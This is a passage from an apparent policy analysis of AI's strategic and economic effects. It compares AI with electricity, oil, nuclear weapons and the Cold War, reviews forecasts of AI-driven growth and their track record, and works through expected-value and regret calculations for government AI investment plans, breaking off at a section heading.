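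Skills matter to how much a country gains from a new technology, because even one invented by a few researchers needs thousands of ordinary engineers to adapt it to factories, hospitals and farms. Ding and Dafoe cite research showing that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities adjusted faster to the demand for computing skills.

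Other scholars think general-purpose technologies reduce differences between countries. Political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that they spread quickly to countries that are behind because private companies develop them and the fixed costs are low. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can own dynamos without having electrified its army. Both sides can find support in the present evidence. Chinese companies match American models within months, as Drezner would expect, but that doesn't show whether Chinese hospitals and factories use AI as well as American ones do.

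In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies the theory to policy. US security officials tend to treat competition with China as a sprint, in which the first country to build AGI wins within a few years. Ding thinks it will be a marathon, in which countries compete for much longer to put AI to use across their economies.

When War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* examined China's policy in August 2025, the policy looked more like preparation for a long competition than a short one. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly unused. Part of that evidence is now out of date, since by July 2026 Beijing was preparing to allow imports of some American chips to ease a shortage.

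Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that the marathon depends on net benefits, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose country A starts using advanced AI three years before country B. A gains 100 a year but loses 40 to these harms, while B gains 90 and loses 10. A nets 60 a year and B nets 80, so B's total catches up with A's twelve years after A started. But if A uses its head start to raise its yearly gains to 130, it nets 90 a year and B never catches up. Ding's theory is therefore least reliable if the sprint's winner can keep widening its lead.

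The theory also rests on few cases. Historians disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose, though nearly every list includes steam, electricity and information technology. They drew up those lists after the technologies had succeeded, so the lists can't show how often a technology that looked general-purpose turned out to have only a few good uses. A government could use the theory to work out how to benefit from AI if AI resembles electricity, but not to estimate how likely that resemblance is.

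### Oil

In *Digital oil*, a policy paper in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) recommend comparing AI and chips with oil. They note that private companies dominate both industries, that governments compete over both, and that the supply chains have weak points. They propose, among other things, international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips, much as governments have built rules and institutions around oil.

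Comparing AI with earlier technologies works best for questions about supply, because a country can depend on imported chips much as Churchill's navy came to depend on imported oil. In both cases, the country can look for more suppliers or produce more at home.

The comparison works less well for questions about timing, because a country burns oil once but can use a chip for years. Suppose a country holds enough oil for 90 days and a million AI chips that each last five years. If an opponent cuts off supplies of both, the country runs out of oil in three months but still has about 800,000 chips after a year. The loss from a chip embargo grows slowly, as the chips wear out and rivals buy better ones. A leader who expects a chip embargo to work as fast as an oil embargo may decide too early that it has failed.

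Oil is a reasonable comparison for chips but a poor one for the models that run on them. Unlike a barrel of oil, a model can be used by two countries at once, and anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret and kept control of them, whereas private companies develop most AI, sell it to the public and sometimes let anyone download it. A successful nuclear test showed that a country had crossed an important threshold. AI's thresholds are harder to recognise, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may be unable to tell whether someone has built AGI even afterwards. A treaty can limit warheads because inspectors know what a warhead is, but a treaty limiting AGI would first need a definition that rivals could agree on and check.

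AI also has a broader range of military uses than nuclear fission. Ding and Dafoe point out that fission had a narrow set of military uses, even though its effects on strategy were complicated. A defence ministry that thinks of AI as a new kind of bomb may look for one decisive device and neglect maintenance, supply and training, where many small improvements could add up.

Some lessons from earlier technologies still apply to AI. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments can track the chips somewhat as they track enriched uranium. Secrecy could also become more important if companies keep their best models for their own research.

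Rivals may also share methods of preventing accidents. The United States shared complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007 but withheld it from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Ding's study of these cases suggests that cooperation depends on how the assistance is given and on the features of the technology, as well as on each side's motives. A government that wants to share AI safety methods with a rival should therefore ask early whether those methods would also help the rival build stronger systems.

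### The early Cold War

Pruet and colleagues think the closest historical parallel may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies arrived together. Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles, nuclear submarines and reconnaissance satellites each changed what the others could do. For example, missiles that could be launched from hidden submarines made it much harder for an enemy to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Experts who studied only submarines or only missiles could have missed this.

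AI could affect sensors, cyber attacks, weapons design and intelligence at once. A government that gives each to a separate office also needs someone to study how they interact. Studying such interactions during the Cold War took decades, new academic disciplines and close work between politicians and technical experts.

The Cold War is weaker evidence that those methods worked. It is a single case, and people study it knowing that it ended without nuclear war. Pruet and colleagues stress that there were close calls and a great deal of luck. Suppose careful management carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and careless management a 40 per cent chance. The chance of peace would then have been 90 per cent under careful management and 60 per cent under careless management, so observing peace would multiply the odds that management was careful by only 1.5.

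In the early Cold War, governments ran or paid for most of the important weapons programmes and knew a great deal about their progress. Today they have to get much of their information about AI from companies, which may have reasons to exaggerate their progress or withhold information. The rivals are also more closely connected. The United States traded little with the Soviet Union, but American companies still sell chips to Chinese ones.

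### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor defend the comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies more fully than anyone else. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

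They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses software as an example:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI tool for programmers | A product has to work reliably, not just occasionally |
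| Adoption by individuals and firms | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Diffusion through organisations and society | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

A breakthrough at the first stage does little to speed up the last one, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when one impresses. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that this argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes.

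In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani announcing a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart of how far AI could transform society and how much institutions and habits will slow it down. Their answer to both is "a great deal". They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with those who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them.

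Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Optimists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay but ask whether governments could make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. For a health minister, how medicines are licensed may therefore deserve more attention than buying AI.

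The essay also gives more weight to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they discussed it only briefly because better AI could not remove obstacles outside AI. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happened. Measuring progress towards it is now one of the new organisation's four research directions.

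### What earlier technologies lacked

Critics of the normal-technology view point to ways in which AI differs from electricity and the other technologies in its reference class.

AI can do some of the thinking that adoption requires, such as helping to write new software, draft procedures and train staff. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for engineers who knew how. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many delays have little to do with a shortage of thinking. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although failing to modernise it is known to be enormously costly. Their reply is strongest in heavily regulated fields and weaker where a new company can build itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change.

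AI also spreads as software, so a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in a day, whereas an electricity company had to lay cables to each building. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion", because people may have access to a tool and hardly use it. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. OpenAI then raised that share sharply by having ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which removed part of a delay that had seemed to come from users.

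The most important difference from earlier technologies is that AI may speed up its own development. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence emerges mostly inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers need feedback from real use, so slow adoption also slows invention. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, whose driverless cars took about 20 years to develop, with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games within hours by playing against itself. If AI research is more like learning chess than learning to drive, AI could improve very quickly without leaving the laboratory, and the explosive-growth models become more relevant. Otherwise, progress will depend on long experience in the world.

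*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also accepts that the labour market may change slowly, but treats this as the wrong question. Since both sides expect modest economic effects in the early years, modest effects so far can't show which side is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with people who expect AI to depart from the historical pattern, since earlier general-purpose technologies also seemed exceptional when they were new.

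More specific predictions are better evidence. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. The forecasting results that Alexander reports already make that prediction look doubtful. But it was about AI's abilities, so their argument about slow diffusion could hold even if it fails. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special setup in 2025–26 would significantly change his view. People could still disagree about whether the AI agents of 2026 are general enough to count.

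A government can accept the normal-technology comparison for some questions and not for others. The comparison is more convincing for national productivity than for cyber attacks or AI research, largely because more people would have to change what they do for productivity to rise. The number of people who would have to change also matters when judging claims of a decisive military advantage.

### A worked estimate of the years to wide use

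A labour ministry might want to know when AI will have an effect across industry the way electricity did in the 1920s. Electricity took 50 years to have that effect, counting from the dynamo of 1871 to 1921. The same delay, counted from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, would end in 2072.

The first adjustment is for infrastructure. Factory owners had to wait 13 years, until 1884, for the steam turbine generator, but AI users already have computers and networks. Subtracting those 13 years from the original 50 leaves 37.

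The next adjustment is for how quickly people take up AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, based on nationally representative US surveys, finds that AI has spread at work as fast as the personal computer did at the same stage. In late 2024, 23 per cent of workers had used it for work in the previous week. The surveys do not compare AI with electricity, so the ministry has to make assumptions. If firms spent 12 of the 37 years buying equipment and learning to use it, and the other 25 reorganising, then taking up AI twice as fast would cut the 12 years to 6 and the total to 31.

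Critics would also argue that AI can help with the reorganising. If AI halves the 25 years this takes, the total falls to 18.5 years. No earlier technology provides evidence for this adjustment.

The ministry could instead use the personal computer (PC) as its reference class. IBM launched its first PC in 1981, and computers helped produce the American productivity boom of the mid-1990s, about 14 years later.

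| Method | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, no adjustment | 50 | 2072 |
| Infrastructure already exists | 37 | 2059 |
| People also take up AI twice as fast | 31 | 2053 |
| AI also halves the time for reorganising | 18.5 | 2041 |
| Personal computer instead of electricity | 14 | 2036 |

Changing the reference class moves the unadjusted date by 36 years, more than the three adjustments combined. The starting point also matters. Offices had used larger computers for decades before 1981, and counting from the invention of the transistor in the 1940s would put the delay for computers at nearly 50 years, about the same as for electricity. Counting AI from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 instead of from ChatGPT moves the unadjusted date from 2072 to 2062.

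The ministry can test these dates against data on AI use. In late 2024, 23 per cent of workers used AI each week, but the surveys found that it assisted only 1 to 5 per cent of all working hours. A 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson covered only firms that already used AI, and found that almost a quarter of them were using AI agents at least moderately.

Suppose the share of hours was 3 per cent in late 2024 and has to reach about 48 per cent, which takes four doublings. To get there by 2036, it must double every three years, while to get there by 2053, it must double only about every seven years. In late 2027 the share would be 6 per cent on the faster path and 4 per cent on the slower one, a difference too small for surveys this imprecise to detect. By late 2030 the shares would be about 12 and 5 per cent, which even a fairly rough survey could tell apart.

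## How far forecasts of AI's effects can be trusted

A labour ministry that cannot wait until 2030 for better data has to rely on forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected unusually detailed forecasts for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

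### What the forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people can, but it did not have to be in wide use.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast to 2030, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
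| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4 per cent. The AI experts put it at 62 per cent, the public at 59 per cent and the superforecasters at 55 per cent.

The forecasters also predicted growth without assuming any scenario. The median was about 2.5 per cent a year to 2030 in every group, barely above the 2.4 per cent of the previous five years. The economists' forecasts for the separate scenarios lead to roughly the same figure:

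0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The economists can expect both large advances in AI and ordinary growth because they think growth would be fairly similar in all three scenarios. If they doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28 per cent and lowered that of slow progress by the same amount, their growth forecast would rise by less than 0.2 points.

The groups disagree more about 2050. The table includes *labour force participation*, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in early 2025.

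| Group | Growth around 2050, no scenario assumed | Growth around 2050 after rapid progress | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The economists' figures imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The United States has seen similar figures before, with growth averaging about 4 per cent from 1951 to 1973 and participation below 60 per cent in the 1960s. No group's median growth forecast is close to the 30 per cent a year in the explosive-growth models.

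The economists' most common reason for their modest forecasts was that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. But they were very unsure about the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives ranges for 2050 that they thought each had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure. These were 1 to 7 per cent for growth and 45.5 to 61 per cent for participation.

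Later surveys had similar results. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 about 80 per cent of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like the world of 2026.

### What economists disagree about

*Variance* measures how widely numbers are spread around their average. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, including their ranges, and divided the variance into four parts.

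| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

For example, suppose two economists, Ann and Ben, both expect economic growth of 3 per cent with rapid AI progress and 2 per cent without it. Ann gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and Ben gives it 30 per cent, so Ann's overall growth forecast is 2.1 per cent and Ben's is 2.3. Now suppose both put the chance at 20 per cent, but Ben expects rapid progress to bring growth of 8 per cent while Ann still expects 3. Ann's forecast is then 2.2 per cent and Ben's is 3.2. Their disagreement about AI's effects puts their forecasts 1 percentage point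 apart, compared with 0.2 points for their disagreement about its progress.

Economists disagree about AI's progress, despite the 0.3 per cent figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17 per cent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent. This disagreement adds little to the spread in growth forecasts because most economists expect AI's progress to change growth only slightly.

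Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so two economists who disagree about which of those is coming will appear to disagree about AI's effects. This cannot explain most of the result, because even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate, the 0.6-point gap between the two growth forecasts would account for only about a quarter of the 16.1 per cent.

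Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. This may be partly because Cunningham compared published forecasts, including those of people inside the AI industry, while the table above covers only economists. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even with incentives to find common ground, and suggests that this is because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

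At least some of the dispute is clearly about AI's effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise economic growth to between 10 and 15 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable forecast for the next 10 to 15 years.

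A finance ministry that can pay for only one study would therefore probably learn more from studying how capable AI affects firms and jobs than from another estimate of when AGI will arrive. For example, it could give AI agents to a random half of its tax offices and compare how many cases each office closes correctly. Surveying more economists would help less, because nearly 80 per cent of the spread in their forecasts is uncertainty that individual economists already express. A security service still needs forecasts of capabilities because it cannot wait for AI to be adopted.

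### Criticisms of the survey

The post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that the survey by Karger and colleagues would provide the best available estimates for some time. The survey's most obvious weakness is its sample. Only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed it, and the final group included just two of the well-known economists the researchers had sought. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but this cannot show whether people with unusual views about AI were more likely to decline.

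Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, criticises it in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He or she gave rapid progress a 49 per cent chance and expected growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050. The post notes that only 30 of the 2,209 people on a list from the AI industry took part, and speculates that employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to spare the time. The bias could also run the other way, since people who expect AI to change the economy may be keener to spend eight hours on the subject.

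A more serious problem is that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. The same forecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so the forecast for 2050 differed little between those scenarios. The calculation would count this forecaster's disagreement with the economists as one about AI's effects, although much of it may be about how capable AI becomes after 2030. The finding that experts disagree mainly about effects is therefore more convincing for 2030 than for 2050.

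Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate capability from adoption more than ten years ahead, because very capable AI could start and run companies itself. Many participants' forecasts may also have stayed too close to past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility, since the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions.

Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with AI help, argues, by contrast, that even the slow scenario is too optimistic. Recent progress in software suggests otherwise. According to Todd, by April 2026 AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability tasks that take a person three hours, and it was on track for about six hours by the end of the year. AI may therefore meet the slow scenario's standard for software well before 2030, although robots may not keep pace.

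### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events up to October 2026. FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
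| Three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
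| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI researchers, median | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but most other people's were even lower. Only company leaders tended to expect too much.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. The first was often choosing a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. The second was expecting scores to rise by equal amounts when they were multiplying. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a similar rise later would take it from 10 to 20 per cent rather than 12.

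The table probably makes forecasters look somewhat less accurate than they were. By October 2026, events could already have shown that a forecast for December was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may well prove too high. The errors are also correlated, because faster progress in AI than expected would make nearly all of the forecasts too low at once. The table therefore shows that people underestimated AI in this period, but it is weak evidence that they always will.

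### How forecasts of military technology turned out

Armed forces often need forecasts that look 20 years or more ahead, because a large weapons programme can take that long. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. Their five sources included a US Army study and an adventure novel. Between four and ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

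Predictions about information technology (sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems) did best, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. An earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar pattern, with about 80 per cent correct for computers and communications and less than half for other fields. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasts of military AI, but less so for forecasts of the robots and drones that would carry it.

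But the test was easy in some respects. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a tested prototype of it, sold it or used it experimentally. They also removed vague predictions and dropped the conditions forecasters had attached. One prediction, that drones would carry lasers to mark targets, did not cover how many armies would have such drones or whether the drones would survive in battle.

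Fye and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were correct. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 would have to come true between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Experts may therefore be much better at predicting what will eventually exist than when it will arrive.

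Neither figure accounts for technologies that nobody predicted. Suppose planners predict ten new weapons, and eight appear, along with five others that the planners never considered. Their predictions were 80 per cent accurate, but they anticipated only 8 of the 13 new weapons, or 62 per cent. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap and warn that it could lead to a catastrophic surprise.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, concludes that such forecasts can guide decisions about research. Forecasting what happens in battle is harder. In *Betting on blue*, Connable (2026) considers the methods and data for forecasting land warfare inadequate, even though land war is by far the most common kind.

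### Why accuracy about capabilities is not enough

A good record of predicting AI test scores is little evidence of skill at forecasting economic growth. Someone who predicts a test score learns within months whether the prediction was right and can correct the method, while a forecast of growth in 2050 can't be checked for more than twenty years. Forecasting growth also requires different knowledge. Company leaders came fairly close on AI's abilities, but Amodei's growth forecast also depends on how quickly builders, hospitals and regulators change. Economists know more about that, though they have never observed an economy with AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes.

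Todd points out that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by 2026. But many people who expect rapid growth in later years made the same prediction, so its success doesn't show who will be right about 2035. Revenue forecasts don't show this either, because a firm can buy AI without producing much more.

Military forecasters also have to predict what armed forces and their enemies will do. Suppose a new sensor has a 76 per cent chance of working by 2040. If it works, the navy has a 50 per cent chance of fitting it to enough ships. If the navy does, the sensor has a 40 per cent chance of still giving an advantage after the enemy responds. The chance of a lasting advantage is then 0.76 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 15 per cent. An adviser who mentions only the 76 per cent makes a lasting advantage look five times as likely as it is.

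### A procedure for using forecasts

A ministry can use forecasts of AI's effects more safely by taking four steps.

1. Split the forecast into *capability*, what AI will be able to do; *adoption*, how widely people will use it; and *effect*, what difference that use will make.
2. Check each part against its own record. Recent forecasts of capability were mostly too low. There is only a short record for adoption and almost none for large effects on growth or war.
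3. Widen the ranges. If only five of ten past outcomes fell inside a forecaster's 80 per cent ranges, widen them until they would have contained eight. Where there is no record, try very different assumptions.
4. Keep the *tails*, the unlikely outcomes at either end, even when most experts agree on the middle.

Suppose the ministry wants to know how much AI will add to national output by 2030. It takes the economists' probabilities for three scenarios and their forecasts that generative AI will assist 8.0 per cent of working hours in the slow scenario, 12.9 in the moderate one and 24.2 in the rapid one. Weighted by those probabilities, the forecasts average 12.6 per cent of hours. If AI raises finished output by 20 per cent in each of those hours, national output rises by 12.6 × 0.2 = 2.5 per cent.

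The ministry then tries probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent for slow, moderate and rapid progress, because capability forecasts have been too low. It also tries gains of 5 and 50 per cent per assisted hour, because it has no good record for the size of that gain.

| Gain in output per assisted hour | Total gain with the economists' probabilities | Total gain with faster progress |
|---|---|---|
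| 5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 7.7% |

More than doubling the probability of rapid progress raises the total by about a fifth, while varying the effect across its possible range changes the total tenfold. The ministry in this example should therefore start by measuring how much finished work people produce with AI.

These averages hide outcomes that a finance ministry should prepare for. The gain is 12 per cent if progress is rapid and each assisted hour yields 50 per cent more, but only 0.4 per cent if progress is slow and each hour yields 5 per cent more. Output could also fall. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists see little risk of a recession soon, but think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next one. Neither such a collapse nor explosive growth appears in the table, so the ministry should list them separately,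 each with a rough range of probabilities.

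## Weighing large payoffs when their probability is disputed

A government that has estimated what AI might be worth still has to choose a plan, usually while its advisers disagree about the odds. It might have three options. It can *support adoption* by training workers and helping firms and agencies use the AI that companies already sell. It can run a *crash programme*, paying at once for huge data centres and a national research effort. Or it can choose a *staged hedge*, building a little now, preparing sites, power supplies and staff, and expanding only if signposts show that AI is advancing very fast.

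The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars, after subtracting the cost of each plan.

| Plan | AI proves transformative | AI proves gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Support adoption | 20 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 60 | −10 |
| Staged hedge | 45 | 6 |

### Expected value

The *expected value* of a plan is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance that AI proves transformative is 30 per cent, the hedge has an expected value of 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 6 = $17.7 billion.

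| Chance that AI proves transformative | Support adoption | Crash programme | Staged hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **11.0** | −3.0 | 9.9 |
| 30% | 13.0 | 11.0 | **17.7** |
| 50% | 15.0 | 25.0 | **25.5** |
| 70% | 17.0 | **39.0** | 33.3 |

If *p* is the chance of transformation, supporting adoption is worth 10 + 10*p*, the hedge 6 + 39*p* and the crash programme −10 + 70*p*. Adoption is the best plan until *p* reaches about 14 per cent, where 29*p* = 4. The hedge is best from there to about 52 per cent, where 31*p* = 16, and the crash programme is best above that.

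The advisers therefore only have to agree on whether the probability lies between 14 and 52 per cent. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance on average, while one superforecaster gave it 49 per cent. If both forecasts refer to the transformative column of this table, the economists and the superforecaster would all recommend the hedge, though the economists would barely prefer it to supporting adoption.

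Expected value uses everything the advisers know about the size and likelihood of the payoffs. It is also a good rule for anyone who makes many separate decisions of similar size, because good and bad luck tend to even out. A government with a $30 trillion economy can apply it to a possible loss of $10 billion, which is about 0.03 per cent of a year's output. Defeat in a major war is different, because the government may not get to make the later decisions that would even things out.

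### Regret

A government without a usable probability can compare plans by *regret*, which is how far a plan's payoff in a given future falls short of the best payoff available in that future. If AI proves transformative, the best plan has a payoff of 60, so supporting adoption alone, with a payoff of 20, has a regret of 40.

| Plan | Regret if transformative | Regret if gradual | Maximum regret |
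|---|---|---|---|
| Support adoption | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged hedge | 15 | 4 | **15** |

The hedge has the smallest maximum regret because its payoff is fairly close to the best plan's in both futures, though it is never the best plan in hindsight.

A more cautious rule, *max-min*, picks the plan with the best worst case. Here that plan is supporting adoption, which never pays less than $10 billion. Compared with the hedge, supporting adoption gives up $25 billion in one future to gain $4 billion in the other. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds max-min often too conservative for a similar reason. It describes a 2012 study by Iverson that instead used regret to compare climate policies when people disagreed about how much the planet would warm and how much damage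 warming would do.

A weakness of using regret is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the choice among the others. Suppose an adviser proposes total mobilisation, with a payoff of 90 if AI is transformative and −60 if it is gradual. The cabinet rejects the plan but leaves it in the table. The best payoff in the transformative future is now 90, so the hedge's maximum regret rises to 45 and the crash programme's to only 30. The crash programme now looks best, although the payoffs of both plans are unchanged. Before calculating regret, officials should therefore remove any plan the government would never carry out.

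### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Expected-value calculations produce strange results when they include a very unlikely future with an enormous payoff. Suppose an adviser adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that a crash programme would give the country permanent dominance worth $100 trillion. That raises the programme's expected value by $100 billion, more than any other figure in the table. If the chance of ordinary transformation is 30 per cent, the programme goes from $6.7 billion behind the hedge to far ahead of it.

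| Chance of permanent dominance | Added to the crash programme's expected value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | Crash programme |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Crash programme |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | Staged hedge |

Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, yet the decision depends on the difference. An adviser who loses the argument can also reverse the result by raising the claimed payoff to $10,000 trillion, without learning anything new about AI. Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it lets a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweigh everything else. The earlier objection to disaster planning, that huge stakes can justify almost any spending, is a specific case of this problem.

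One reply is that a crash programme might also cause huge losses, by leading to a war or to an AI system that people cannot control. If it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, the expected loss cancels out the expected gain, and the choice again depends on the original table. But the two would cancel exactly only by coincidence. If the chance of disaster were 2 in 10,000, the same reasoning would be as strong a case against the programme as it had been for it.

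Some people would ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as 1 in 10,000. This stops the adviser, but it also dismisses real dangers when someone describes them in enough detail. A 1 in 2,000 chance of a disastrous cyber attack is above that level, but if an analyst splits it into ten types of attack, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, the government would ignore all of them.

Others would cap how much any payoff can count. If nothing counts for more than $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of dominance adds only $1 billion to the crash programme's expected value, and the hedge still scores higher. But the cap treats all payoffs above it as equal, so a plan that saves 10 million lives could score the same as one that saves a billion.

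A finance ministry can ask how much each extra billion dollars would change the odds of disaster. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI all have enormous stakes, so the ministry cannot divide money among them based on stakes alone. If $1 billion for disease monitoring would prevent more expected harm than $1 billion for AI, the ministry should fund the monitoring, even if AI could do more damage in total.

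People who worry about transformative AI have a good answer to the objection about tiny probabilities, which is that theirs are not tiny. Cities build defences against floods that have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and few people call that fanatical. The objection is a reason to distrust a case for a crash programme that depends on a 1 in 10,000 chance, but it has little force against someone who puts the chance at 14 per cent and can explain why.

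### Risk aversion

A government may also count losses more heavily than gains. If it counts every dollar lost as two, the crash programme scores −20 in the gradual future, and the chance of transformation must exceed 63 per cent, rather than 52, for the programme to beat the hedge. Weighting losses this way is more reasonable for a small ministry that would have to close hospitals to cover a $10 billion loss than for a great power. It is least reasonable when it reflects a minister's fear of embarrassing headlines.

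### Gains that come at a rival's expense

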